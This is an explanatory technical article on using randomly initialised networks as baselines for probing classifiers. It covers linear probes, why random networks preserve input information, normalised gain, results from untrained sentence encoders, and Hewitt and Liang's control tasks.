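# Random-initialisation baselines for linear probes: what probe accuracy shows about learned structure

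## Probes and the floor set by an untrained network

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property of an input from a neural network's internal activations. For example, to find out whether a language model tracks parts of speech, a researcher runs a few thousand sentences through it, records the activations at one layer, and trains a probe to predict each word's part of speech from them. If the probe does well, the activations carry the property in some form. This does not show that training put it there, because probes often do well on networks whose weights still have their initial random values. Researchers therefore run the same probe on randomly initialised copies of the network and use the copies' score as a floor. Only the part of the trained network's score above this floor counts as evidence of learning.

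### Hidden states, probes and scores

A network processes its input in layers, and the vector of activations it computes at a given layer is the hidden state. Transformers, the architecture of today's language models, have one hidden state per token (a word or a piece of one) at every layer. Belinkov, in *Probing Classifiers*, writes the hidden state at layer l as f_l(x), where f is the model under study and x is the input. The probe is a function g that maps f_l(x) to the property z. Training adjusts only g and keeps the weights of f frozen.

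The simplest choice of g is a linear probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave it the form

g(h) = softmax(W h + b),

where h is the hidden state, W holds one row of weights per label, b holds one offset per label, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Each label's score is a weighted sum of activations, so the boundary between any two labels is flat. Fitting such a probe is a convex problem, which means that the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. For a property with numerical values, linear regression takes the place of the classifier. An MLP probe (short for multilayer perceptron) inserts one or more hidden layers of its own between h and the output, and can therefore compute nonlinear functions of the hidden state.

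A probe should be judged by its accuracy on held-out data, meaning examples that were not used to fit it. Decodability means this held-out score for a stated kind of probe. Accuracy on the training data can be much higher, as Tsou, Vargas and colleagues (2023) show in *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift*. They trained linear probes on the last layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to classify tweets as positive or negative, using 300 tweets for fitting and 59 for testing, and repeated this over 50 reshuffles. When GPT-2 had random weights, the probes classified 85.7% of the training tweets correctly but only 57.8% of the held-out ones, so most of the training score came from memorisation. With GPT-2's pretrained weights, held-out accuracy was 86.3%.

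Researchers usually score regression probes with R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared prediction errors to the squared deviations of the true values from their mean. R² is 1 if every prediction is perfect and 0 if the probe always predicts the mean. On held-out data it can fall below 0.

Belinkov asks whether a hypothetical probing score of 87.8 is high or low. The oldest baseline is chance level, the score from guessing or from always predicting the most common label. Beating it shows that the hidden state contains information about the property, but that information may already have been in the input. For example, if a word's ending marks the past tense and the hidden state still identifies the word, a probe for tense will beat chance whatever the layers in between have done. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that a guessing baseline mixes structure the model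 computed with structure already present in the input, and that a randomised copy of the same architecture separates them.

The data processing inequality states that when h depends on z only through the input x, the mutual information between z and h cannot exceed the mutual information between z and x. No layer, trained or untrained, can therefore add information about z that the input lacked, but training can change the form of that information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion next to the hexadecimal dump of an image file. The dump holds more information, but a person in the savannah could act only on the picture.

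### Why a random network keeps information about its input

A transformer begins by looking up a vector for each token. Before training, that vector consists of random numbers, and the lookup amounts to multiplying a very long vector (a single 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary, zeros elsewhere) by a random matrix. One might expect this to scramble everything. A result from 1984, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, explains why it does not. As Freksen (2021), in *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms*, states it, for any set of n points and any tolerance ε between 0 and 1 there is a map f into m dimensions, with m of the order of ε⁻² log n, such that for every pair of points x and y

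(1 − ε) ‖x − y‖² ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² ≤ (1 + ε) ‖x − y‖².

The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that all squared distances between points can be preserved to within a fraction ε, using a number of dimensions that grows only with the logarithm of the number of points and does not depend on the original dimension. A suitably scaled random linear map, drawn without looking at the data, achieves this with high probability. Rojo and Nguyen (2010), in *Improving the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma*, give an explicit sufficient number of dimensions from the earlier literature, m ≥ 24 ln n / (3ε² − 2ε³), and then reduce it by at least 13%. For 10,000 points, the unreduced formula guarantees an ε of about 0.35 with a hidden state of 768 dimensions and about 0.14 with one of 4,096.

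Linear probes use dot products, and Freksen shows that random maps preserve these too, with an error of at most ε‖x‖‖y‖. Suppose a unit vector w separates two classes of unit-length inputs, so that w·x is above 0.4 for one class and below −0.4 for the other. After a random map f with ε = 0.35, f(w)·f(x) is still above 0.05 for the first class and below −0.05 for the second. A separating direction therefore still exists, and training the probe has a good chance of finding it.

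Real networks also contain nonlinear units such as the ReLU, which passes on a positive input and outputs zero for a negative one. *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* (2015) extends the argument to deep networks of this kind and finds that they preserve the metric structure of the data, though each layer distorts distances according to the angle between the inputs. The 2015 paper concludes that distances shrink most when the angle is small. Gulcu and Güngör (2019), in *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"*, argue the reverse and reject the conclusion that random networks can serve as universal classifiers. They still accept that the random projections preserve distances, which is all that the argument for a floor requires.

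Random nonlinear units can even make a property easier for a linear probe to read. Suppose the property is whether two yes-or-no facts a and b, coded as +1 and −1, agree. No linear probe can determine this from a and b alone. Now add one ReLU unit with arbitrary weights, r = max(0, 0.6a + 0.2b). The sum r − 0.3a − 0.1b equals 0.4 when a and b agree and 0.2 when they differ, so a linear probe with access to a, b and r solves the task exactly. Almost any other pair of weights would also work. A wide random layer has hundreds of such units, and the probe only has to learn how to weight them.

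Alain and Bengio saw the effect in a small convolutional network for classifying handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Before any training, probe error on test images fell from 8% at the input to 2% within the network, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) gives a more extreme case, a simulation in which a linear probe is trained to recover a variable z that the network never receives directly. In a randomly initialised MLP, the probe's R² rises smoothly with width and is close to 1 at about 100 units. That MLP is far from linear. At 1,024 units, 2,000 test points produce 1,988 different combinations of active and inactive ReLUs on average.

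Transformers have a further route for preserving the input, the residual connection. Each layer adds its output to what it received, which Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, write as

r⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = r⁽ˡ⁾ + Δ⁽ˡ⁾.

Residual connections make the hidden state at any layer the sum of the original token embedding and all layer outputs so far. Token identity therefore stays in the sum, where a linear probe can look for it. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for meaningful features in single dimensions of three open language models and scored them by AUC, on which guessing gives 0.5. Randomly initialised copies of the models reached 0.60 to 0.68. The paper attributes these scores to this kind of leakage, in which similarity between input embeddings passes through random projections.

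Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. It gives each token a weighted average of vectors from other tokens, with weights that depend on how well a "query" from one token matches a "key" from another. At initialisation the match scores are all close to zero, so the weights are almost equal. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) analysed this case in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, using a GPT-style model with 768 dimensions, 12 heads and weights of standard deviation 0.02. The scaled match scores have a variance of about 0.008, so the attention output at position m is approximately a random linear map of the plain average of the first m tokens. This average loses most of the information about word order but keeps some about which words occurred, which is enough for a probe to beat chance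 on many sentence-level properties.

The hidden states of an untrained transformer can also reveal a token's position. The average of m independent vectors has a variance proportional to 1/m, so later tokens receive smaller attention outputs. Chi and colleagues fed sequences of 512 random vectors into a frozen, untrained transformer without positional embeddings and trained a two-layer ReLU probe to predict each vector's position from the hidden states. The probe succeeded, and its accuracy increased with the number of transformer layers. Neighbouring positions also have similar hidden states, because the averages at positions m and m + 1 share m tokens. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) finds this similarity from the first attention layer onwards, for most common weight initialisations.

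The carried-over embedding can have a smaller variance than the attention output it is added to. In Chi and colleagues' formulas, each token's own embedding has a variance of 0.0004, while the first attention output has a variance of 0.094 at position 1 and 0.0002 at position 512. With these settings, the embedding has the larger variance only after about position 236.

### What depth takes away

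The mechanisms that preserve information weaken as more random layers are added. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) attribute this to asymmetric activation functions such as the ReLU. Because a ReLU never outputs a negative number, its outputs have a positive mean, and the next random matrix maps that mean to a direction that all inputs share. Two unrelated random inputs start with a cosine similarity near 0. With simplified blocks that have no residual connections or normalisation, their expected similarity rises to 1/π (about 0.32) after one block and about 0.49 after two, and it tends to 1 as more blocks are added.

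Uniform attention speeds up this rise in similarity because averaging cancels the differences between tokens and keeps what they share. When Li and colleagues followed one simplified block with an average over 128 tokens, similarity between sequences rose to 0.98. Residual connections slow the process considerably. In a complete 12-layer random transformer, similarity was 0.46. It was 0.25 with the attention sublayers removed and almost zero with attention alone.

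Rank collapse is the theorists' term for the end state in which all tokens in a sequence have the same hidden state, so nothing specific to any one token can be decoded. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) cites earlier work in which token states became nearly identical after 12 layers at initialisation. According to *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022), residual connections prevent full collapse at any finite depth, but token states still align within a few layers unless the designer scales down each layer's contribution as the network gets deeper. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) likewise identifies sufficiently strong residual connections as the key safeguard.

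A linear probe can still work when hidden states are highly similar, because the offset b absorbs the component they all share and the probe can use the remainder. Probing becomes harder when the remainder is tiny, or when averaging has already merged the differences that the probe needs. How much information about a property survives therefore depends on the architecture, the initial scale of the weights and the layer, so a researcher can infer little about one network from the floor measured on another.

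The floor also depends on the property being probed. *Inside the Loop* (2026) trained transformers to follow a chain of links through a permutation and probed for the node reached at each hop. On an untrained model, every probe's accuracy was within 0.008 of chance (1/16). Apparently, a probe cannot recover an answer that requires several dependent lookups from a blurred average of the prompt.

### Measuring the floor

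To build a floor, a researcher repeats the experiment with only the network's weights replaced. The random network has the same architecture and tokeniser as the trained one, and its weights come from the same distribution that the developers used before training. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on the same layer, with the same split of the data into training and test examples, and tries the same number of learning rates and regularisation strengths. If the researcher picks the best of 24 layers for the trained network, they do the same for the random one, because otherwise part of the difference in accuracy comes from the search.

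The choice of which weights to randomise should be stated, because it determines what the baseline measures. In one experiment, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* randomises the transformer blocks but keeps the trained embeddings. That floor includes whatever training put into the embeddings, so comparing the trained model with it isolates the contribution of the later layers. Randomising all the weights measures the effect of training as a whole. Some developers publish a step-0 checkpoint, which contains the weights saved before the first training update. This gives the model's own starting point, but it is only one random initialisation.

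A floor measured from a single random initialisation can mislead. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) compared pretrained models of brain recordings with copies that had random weights. Two independent draws of the same model's random weights differed in score by 0.030 on average. The largest gap was for a model called LaBraM on the APAVA dataset, where one draw scored 0.857 and the other 0.741. Many apparent gains from pretraining were no larger than the differences between draws. On sleep staging and on emotion recognition, the random copy matched or beat the pretrained version for three of six models. The largest sleep-staging gain, 0.135 for a model called CBraMod, exceeds the largest gap between draws, but a gain of 0.03 from one draw of each version would be very weak evidence that pretraining helped. Several draws give a mean floor and a spread around it, and a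 hundred allow a formal significance test.

Probing studies still need other controls alongside the random-initialisation floor. One is an input floor, the score of a predictor given only a simple description of the input and no network, which can be higher than the random-initialisation floor. The random-initialisation floor also doesn't show how much the probe itself contributed to the accuracy. To assess that, researchers use selectivity (accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on a control task with arbitrary labels) and description length (the number of bits needed to transmit the labels given the hidden states).

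### Gain and normalised gain

The gain over the floor is a subtraction:

gain = trained score − floor.

An improvement from 0.95 to 0.99 closes most of the remaining distance to a perfect score, while one from 0.50 to 0.54 closes little of it. The normalised gain takes this into account:

normalised gain = (trained score − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the ceiling is the highest attainable score. Suppose a probe on a trained network reaches 0.86 and the ceiling is 1. If random copies score 0.78, the gain is 0.08 and the normalised gain 0.08/0.22, or 0.36. If random copies score 0.55, the gain is 0.31 and the normalised gain 0.31/0.45, or 0.69. A reader who saw only the 0.86 could not tell the two cases apart.

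*The Signs Were Always There* reports that training raised the probe score from 0.603 to 0.763 for Google's Gemma 3-4B and from 0.679 to 0.844 for Mistral 7B. The raw gains are almost equal, at 0.160 and 0.165, but normalised with a ceiling of 1 they become 0.40 and 0.51, because Mistral's random copy left less room for improvement. Each floor comes from one random seed, so the difference between the normalised gains deserves some caution.

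Normalising also magnifies errors in the floor, particularly when the floor is high. In the worked example, shifting the floor of 0.78 by the EEG study's average of 0.03 in either direction gives a normalised gain between 0.26 and 0.44. The same shift around a floor of 0.55 gives a gain between 0.67 and 0.71. The ceiling matters just as much, and 1 is often out of reach because annotators disagree and some labels are wrong. Belinkov lists human performance, the best published result and a dedicated model trained directly on the inputs as possible upper bounds. With a ceiling of 0.90, the floor of 0.78 gives a normalised gain of 0.67, nearly double the gain with a ceiling of 1.

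When probe accuracy on the untrained network is already at its maximum, neither formula can detect learning. In the simulation from *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, both the wide random network and the trained one allow near-perfect recovery of z, but the geometry of their hidden states differs in ways that probe accuracy doesn't show. Training concentrates the variance in two leading directions, whereas the random network spreads it over hundreds, and a reverse regression from z to the hidden state explains only about 20% of the random network's variance.

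### Presence, readability and use

Saying that a network "represents" a property can mean that the information is present in the hidden state, that training made it easier to read, or that the network uses it to produce its output. A probe that scores above chance on held-out data establishes that the information is present, but probes on random networks can do this too. A gain over the floor set by an untrained network is evidence that training made the information easier for that kind of probe to read. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue that claims about linear representations are well defined only for a stated model, location in the network, definition of the feature and evaluation dataset. The same restriction applies to any gain over the floor.

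Comparing probe scores cannot show whether a model uses a property, because use is a causal matter. Belinkov describes experiments in which he and two colleagues trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, making it useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from those models' hidden states. To test for use, researchers have to change the hidden state and observe the output. According to *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), Elazar and colleagues did this by finding the directions from which a linear probe decodes a feature, removing them from the hidden states, and measuring how much the model's own performance changed.

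## Untrained sentence encoders, 2018 to 2021

The random-initialisation baseline came into language probing through work on sentence encoders, networks that turn a sentence of any length into a single vector. The usual encoder at the time was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a sentence word by word and updates its hidden state at each step. A BiLSTM runs one LSTM forwards and another backwards and joins their hidden states at every word. To get one vector per sentence, BiLSTM-last takes the final hidden state, while BiLSTM-max takes the largest value in each dimension across all the words. These networks are small by today's standards, but most of the difficulties in interpreting the baseline already appear in them.

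*Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data* (2017) includes an early example of an untrained sentence encoder, a BiLSTM-max that takes GloVe vectors as input. GloVe is a set of pretrained word embeddings in which words used in similar ways have similar vectors. *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) then compared untrained encoders with trained ones on ten probing tasks. Each task had 100,000 sentences for training the probe and 10,000 for testing it, with equal numbers of each label. The probe was an MLP, except on the word content task, where a linear probe did better. All encoders received the same frozen, pretrained fastText word embeddings.

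The table gives test accuracy in per cent for the untrained BiLSTM-max and for the same network after training on English–French translation. The "averaged vectors" control has no encoder and averages the fastText vectors of a sentence's words. The upper bound is the paper's estimate of the best score one could reasonably expect.

| Task | What the probe predicts | Averaged vectors | Untrained | Trained on translation | Upper bound |
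|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentLen | Sentence length, in six bins | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 | 100 |
| WC | Which of 1,000 words occurs | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 | 100 |
| TreeDepth | Depth of the parse tree | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 | 84.0 |
| TopConst | Sequence of top-level phrases | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 | 84.0 |
| BShift | Whether two adjacent words have swapped places | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 | 98.0 |
| Tense | Tense of the main verb | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 85.0 |
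| SubjNum | Singular or plural subject | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 | 88.0 |
| ObjNum | Singular or plural object | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 | 86.5 |
| SOMO | Whether one word is a substitute | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 | 81.2 |
| CoordInv | Whether two clauses are in reverse order | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 | 85.0 |

The translation encoder scores 89.5 on tense, where chance is 50, but this is only 0.3 points above the untrained encoder. The score is therefore weak evidence that learning to translate teaches a network about tense. Training raises the score by between 3 and about 10 points on seven other tasks, makes no difference on SOMO, and lowers the score by 30.5 points on word content.

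Training on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) left BiLSTM-max below its untrained copy on all ten probing tasks, by 11.2 points on SOMO and by 1.3 to 5.5 on the rest. Conneau and colleagues nevertheless found that inference was the best of their training tasks for practical uses of the sentence vectors. On a film-review sentiment task, for example, it raised accuracy from 75.6 to 79.2. A score below the untrained baseline means that training made the property harder for the probe to read, which can happen even as the network becomes more useful.

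The upper bounds can also be unreliable. For tense, an automatic parser produced the labels, and the bound of 85.0 is the percentage of 200 labels that one author judged correct. A probe can exceed this bound by learning the parser's mistakes, and even the untrained network does, scoring 89.2. Because this floor is above the upper bound, the normalised gain has a negative denominator and is meaningless.

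### What word vectors and random recurrence explain

Conneau and colleagues attribute most of the untrained scores to the fastText vectors and the random recurrence. Word embeddings encode tense and number, which often repeat within a sentence. In 95.2% of the test sentences for the tense task, the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence, so an average of the word vectors nearly always indicates the right tense. The same holds for number in 75.9% of sentences in the subject task and 78.7% in the object task. On the tense task, the random encoder scores 0.1 points higher than the average of the word vectors.

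An average cannot register word order, which is why it scores 50.8 on swapped words. Recurrence can. Leaving out the LSTM's gates and nonlinearities, the update is

h_t = W x_t + U h_{t−1},

where x_t is the current word's vector and W and U are matrices. Written out, this becomes

h_t = W x_t + U W x_{t−1} + U² W x_{t−2} + …

The network multiplies a word by U once for each step since the word appeared, so the same word has a different effect at each distance. This works with almost any random matrix, so U doesn't have to be learned.

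*No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) combines trained word vectors with untrained encoders. It tests three kinds of random encoder on top of 300-dimensional GloVe vectors. The first, BOREP ("bag of random embedding projections"), multiplies every word vector by the same random matrix and pools the results, so word order has no effect. The second is a random BiLSTM. The third is an echo state network, a simpler recurrent network whose random matrix is scaled so that the influence of earlier words fades. All three produce 4,096-dimensional sentence vectors, which Wieting and Kiela probed with logistic regression.

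BOREP, the random LSTM and the echo state network scored 86.3, 86.6 and 86.6 on tense, and 79.3, 79.5 and 79.7 on object number, so word order evidently matters little for these two tasks. On swapped words, BOREP stayed at chance with 49.8, while the random LSTM reached 55.2 and the echo state network 62.9. In the same order, the encoders scored 54.1, 63.1 and 60.3 on reversed clauses, and 71.3, 76.2 and 76.2 on top-level phrases. Training also helped more on these last three tasks. SkipThought, trained to predict neighbouring sentences, beat the best random encoder by about 6 points on each of them, compared with 3.6 on tense. The comparison is a little uneven, because SkipThought used older word embeddings and had 4,800 dimensions. On word content, BOREP scored 97.1, higher than either trained encoder in the study.

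BOREP's scores also show the effect of vector size. Pooling the same GloVe vectors directly, without BOREP's random projection, gives 300 dimensions and scores of 87.5 on word content and 62.7 on top-level phrases, roughly 9 points below BOREP on each. Wieting and Kiela cite Thomas Cover's 1965 theorem that classes become easier to separate with a flat boundary after a nonlinear map into more dimensions. A linear probe on a wider vector also has more weights to fit. Wieting and Kiela recommend comparing a trained encoder only with random ones of the same dimension.

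Architecture changes the untrained baseline even more. In Conneau and colleagues' results for top-level phrases, untrained BiLSTM-last scored 76.3, untrained BiLSTM-max 71.8 and an untrained convolutional network 47.5. After training on French translation, their scores were much closer, at 81.6, 81.9 and 77.6. The convolutional network had the lowest trained score but by far the largest gain, 30.1 points. Ranking the networks by gain therefore shows which one improved most, not which one ended up with the most readable syntax.

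### The odd word out

SOMO, short for "semantic odd man out", does not fit this explanation. To make an item, Conneau and colleagues replaced one noun or verb in a sentence with another that forms about equally common pairs with the words on either side, for example changing "real or a ploy" to "real or a spoonful". The probe has to detect whether a sentence has been altered. Averaged word vectors scored 54.2 and untrained BiLSTM-last 51.1, both close to chance, but untrained BiLSTM-max scored 73.3. Positional information shouldn't help, since the substitute can be anywhere in the sentence. Accuracy also hardly changed while Conneau and colleagues trained the encoder on translation, and they concluded that other biases in the architecture must be responsible. They found no pattern in the network's errors. It labelled 83% of a sample of sentences as altered, including many that people found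 acceptable.

Wieting and Kiela could not reproduce the effect. Their random LSTM, also with max-pooling, scored 49.7 on SOMO, and their two trained encoders reached only 53.0 and 54.5. The type of probe does not explain the difference, because Conneau and colleagues' BiLSTM-max scored 73.0 with logistic regression too. The two studies used different word vectors and network sizes, but these probably do not explain a 23-point gap.

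Another possibility is an artefact that Wieting and Kiela found in earlier code. Software processes sentences in batches and pads them with zeros to a common length. If max-pooling includes the padding, a zero replaces the maximum in any dimension where the sentence's own values are all negative. The number of zeros in a sentence's vector then depends on which other sentences share its batch. In a set of product reviews, this changed the vectors of 59% of the sentences, and 82% of those were positive reviews, so the probe could use the zeros to help predict the label. Wieting and Kiela did not test SOMO for the artefact, so it is only a possible explanation. Either way, the failed replication makes the 73.3 weak evidence that a random BiLSTM can detect a word that doesn't belong.

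### Word identity and the supply of labels

The random encoders in both studies used pretrained word embeddings. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, instead set all the weights of their untrained BiLSTM at random, including the word vectors, and froze them. An MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units then predicted each word's grammatical tag from the hidden state for that word.

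Zhang and Bowman used two sets of tags for the same newspaper text, one with 45 parts of speech and one with 1,327 "supertags" from combinatory categorial grammar (CCG). Supertags specify how a word combines with the phrases around it, so they depend more on context. As an input floor, Zhang and Bowman gave every word the tag it most often had in the probe's training data. They also repeated the experiment with 10% and 1% of the probe's training sentences. In the table, the trained network is a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences, and both networks' scores are for the first LSTM layer.

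| Labels | Probe data | Commonest tag per word | Untrained LSTM | Trained language model | Gain over the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 | 3.0 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.0 | 5.5 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 | 20.3 |
| CCG supertag | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.0 | 7.6 |
| CCG supertag | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 13.1 |
| CCG supertag | 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 | 23.0 |

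A second draw of random weights changed these untrained scores by at most 1.1 points, far less than the growth in the gain.

An untrained network can reach the high scores in the 100% rows without encoding syntax. Each word has its own random vector, and with enough labelled examples the probe can memorise which tag goes with which vector. A probe on the random word vectors alone scored 90.2 on parts of speech, almost the same as giving each word its most common tag. The LSTM layer adds traces of the neighbouring words, which lets the probe memorise combinations. For example, "run" is usually a noun after "the" and a verb after "they". Tens of thousands of labelled sentences cover most of the common combinations, so what the probe memorises also works on the test sentences.

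With 1% of the data, most word combinations never appear in training, and random vectors don't help the probe generalise to them. The vector for "cat" is no closer to the vector for "dog" than to the one for "because", so a labelled example of one word doesn't help classify the others. A trained network gives similar hidden states to words with similar roles, so one label covers many cases. In the untrained network, traces of neighbouring words even lowered accuracy. The word vectors alone scored 79.1 on parts of speech, against 74.5 for the LSTM layer above them.

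To check this account, Zhang and Bowman trained probes to identify a word a few places away from the current one, choosing from about 1,000 words of medium frequency. Probes on the untrained LSTMs were more accurate than those on any trained network. Since training made the exact neighbouring words harder to recover, better memory for them cannot explain why the trained networks did better at tagging.

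Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, doubted that this settles the matter. They showed that trained transformers also keep a good deal of exact context. A probe on BERT's third layer could name the next word 62.3% of the time, compared with about 12% or less from its input layer. A trained network might store neighbouring words in a more convenient form than a random one, for instance by recording what kind of word comes next. Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that no existing baseline, including random encoders, can rule this out. Their objection is stronger against claims to have found syntax in a hidden state than against the narrower claim that training made the tags easier to read, since storing the context in a more convenient form would also make the tags easier to read.

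Whether the gain is positive can depend on how much data the probe is trained on. One of Zhang and Bowman's networks was an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input sentence. With all the labels, its first layer scored 92.4 on parts of speech, below the untrained network's 93.7. With 1% of the labels, it scored 81.4, nearly 7 points above the untrained network given the same 1%. Reports of a gain should therefore include the number of labelled examples the probe had. Researchers later based a separate measure, description length, on how much labelled data a probe needs.

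Using less training data does not always make the comparison clearer, however. Kunz and Kuhlmann trained probes to label the grammatical relation between two words. Probes on BERT's input layer scored higher than probes on its sixth layer with up to 1,024 training examples, but lower with more. They suspect that the input layer makes very common words such as "the" easier to memorise. In ELMo, an LSTM language model, repeating each input-layer vector to double its length improved probe scores on small training sets, although the copy added no information. They advise plotting accuracy over a range of training-set sizes, because results from a single small training set can favour either representation for reasons unrelated to linguistic structure.

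### Trained and random word embeddings

Replacing pretrained embeddings with random ones shows how much of a random encoder's baseline score comes from the embeddings. When Wieting and Kiela did this, the best scores on ten practical tasks fell by 5.4 points on average. Sentiment classification lost up to 9.3 points, while paraphrase detection lost 0.9. A random vector for a word that wasn't in the classifier's training data carries no information about sentiment. But if that word occurs in both sentences of a pair, its vectors still match, which helps the classifier judge whether the sentences mean the same thing.

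Starting from random word vectors can lower probing scores more than task accuracy. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained encoders on natural language inference, starting from either GloVe or random word vectors and updating them during training. They then probed the sentence vectors for tense, subject number and object number, three of the properties Conneau and colleagues had used. With a random start, accuracy was 12 to 24 points lower on tense, depending on the encoder, and 4 to 11 points lower on subject and object number. The largest drop was on tense, from 83.7 to 60.1, for an encoder that just adds up the word vectors. Accuracy on the inference task fell by 5 to 7 points.

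Starting from random initialisation, BiLSTM-max scored 62.9 on tense after training on almost 400,000 sentence pairs. Conneau and colleagues' BiLSTM-max, with fastText vectors and an untrained encoder, had scored 89.2. The studies differ in network size and probe details, so the size of the gap is unreliable, but most of the tense information a probe can read from these encoders evidently comes from the word embeddings.

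Ravichander and colleagues also ran the constant-property experiment from Belinkov's survey, using about 70,000 sentence pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Probe accuracy on tense was still 82.8 for a BiLSTM trained on these pairs, compared with 82.9 for one trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. Results for subject and object number were similar. Because GloVe vectors already encode tense before the BiLSTM is trained, the team repeated the test with random word vectors. Accuracy on tense dropped to between 61 and 64, again with little difference between the two training sets.

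Ravichander and colleagues interpret these scores, which are above the chance level of 50, as evidence that networks learn to encode properties they do not need. The experiment does not show that the encoding is learned, because it compared the scores with chance and not with those of an untrained encoder. A random BiLSTM with random word vectors might well score above 50 too, through word identity alone.

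A simpler test used a network trained to judge whether two strings start with the same letter, "a" or "b". Half the strings also had a "c" inserted at a random later position. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Detection got worse as the hidden state shrank, which suggests that a network with spare capacity retains irrelevant details of its input.

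The word "untrained" covers two different baselines. Conneau and colleagues' untrained encoder had random weights but trained word embeddings, so its baseline of 89.2 on tense includes what fastText had learned from large amounts of text. The gain of 0.3 over that baseline measures only what training the encoder on translation added. Zhang and Bowman's untrained network also had random embeddings, so a gain over its baseline includes the effect of training the embeddings. Papers should specify which parts of an untrained network were random, as with a transformer's blocks and embeddings. Reporting both baselines shows how much of the trained score the embeddings account for.

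## Equal accuracy at different cost: control tasks and description length

A probe can score almost the same on a trained network and an untrained one while relying on different information in each. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) reports a clear example in ELMo, which has two LSTM layers on top of a layer of word vectors. An MLP probe predicted parts of speech with 97.0% accuracy from ELMo's second layer and 97.1% from an untrained BiLSTM on top of the same word vectors. By this comparison, the second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech. Researchers responded by also measuring how easily a probe could have memorised its labels, and how much data or how large a probe was needed to reach a given accuracy.

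### Control tasks and selectivity

A word's part of speech depends partly on the word and partly on its context. Hewitt and Liang built a control task in which only the word matters. They drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence. In this small example, the draw happens to make "run" an adjective:

| Word | They | run | daily | The | run | ended |
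|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag | pronoun | verb | adverb | determiner | noun | verb |
| Control tag | noun | adjective | verb | preposition | adjective | noun |

Hewitt and Liang drew the control tags at random, with the same frequencies as the real tags, which keeps the two tasks comparable. Knowledge of English doesn't help a probe predict random tags, so it has to identify each word and recall the tag it saw for that word in training. It can only guess the tags of words that weren't in the training data. The highest accuracy it can reach is therefore the share of test tokens whose words appeared in training, plus a few correct guesses.

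The table shows the percentage accuracy of three probes on ELMo's first layer for both sets of tags, and the difference between the two accuracies, which is the selectivity.

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real tags and 21.6 points more accurate on arbitrary ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the usual way to constrain a probe, did not help. At a rate of 0.4, selectivity fell to 4.1. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy on the real tags, so the task did not require most of the large MLP's capacity.

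Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the real tags, not that it did. Hewitt and Liang also compared the mistakes of the two kinds of probe. The MLP often labelled singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. They suspect that it combined separate cues for "plural" and "proper noun", in which case the combination came from the probe rather than from ELMo.

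Running the same probes on the untrained BiLSTM gives the following comparison. The control scores follow by subtraction.

| Network | Linear: real | Control | Selectivity | MLP: real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained BiLSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

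Word identity is hardest to recover from ELMo's second layer. Hewitt and Liang conclude that if a probe on that layer still matches the untrained network's accuracy, it must be using information other than word identity, which ELMo must have learned. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because an MLP that recovers 88.2% of the arbitrary tags can evidently still identify most words.

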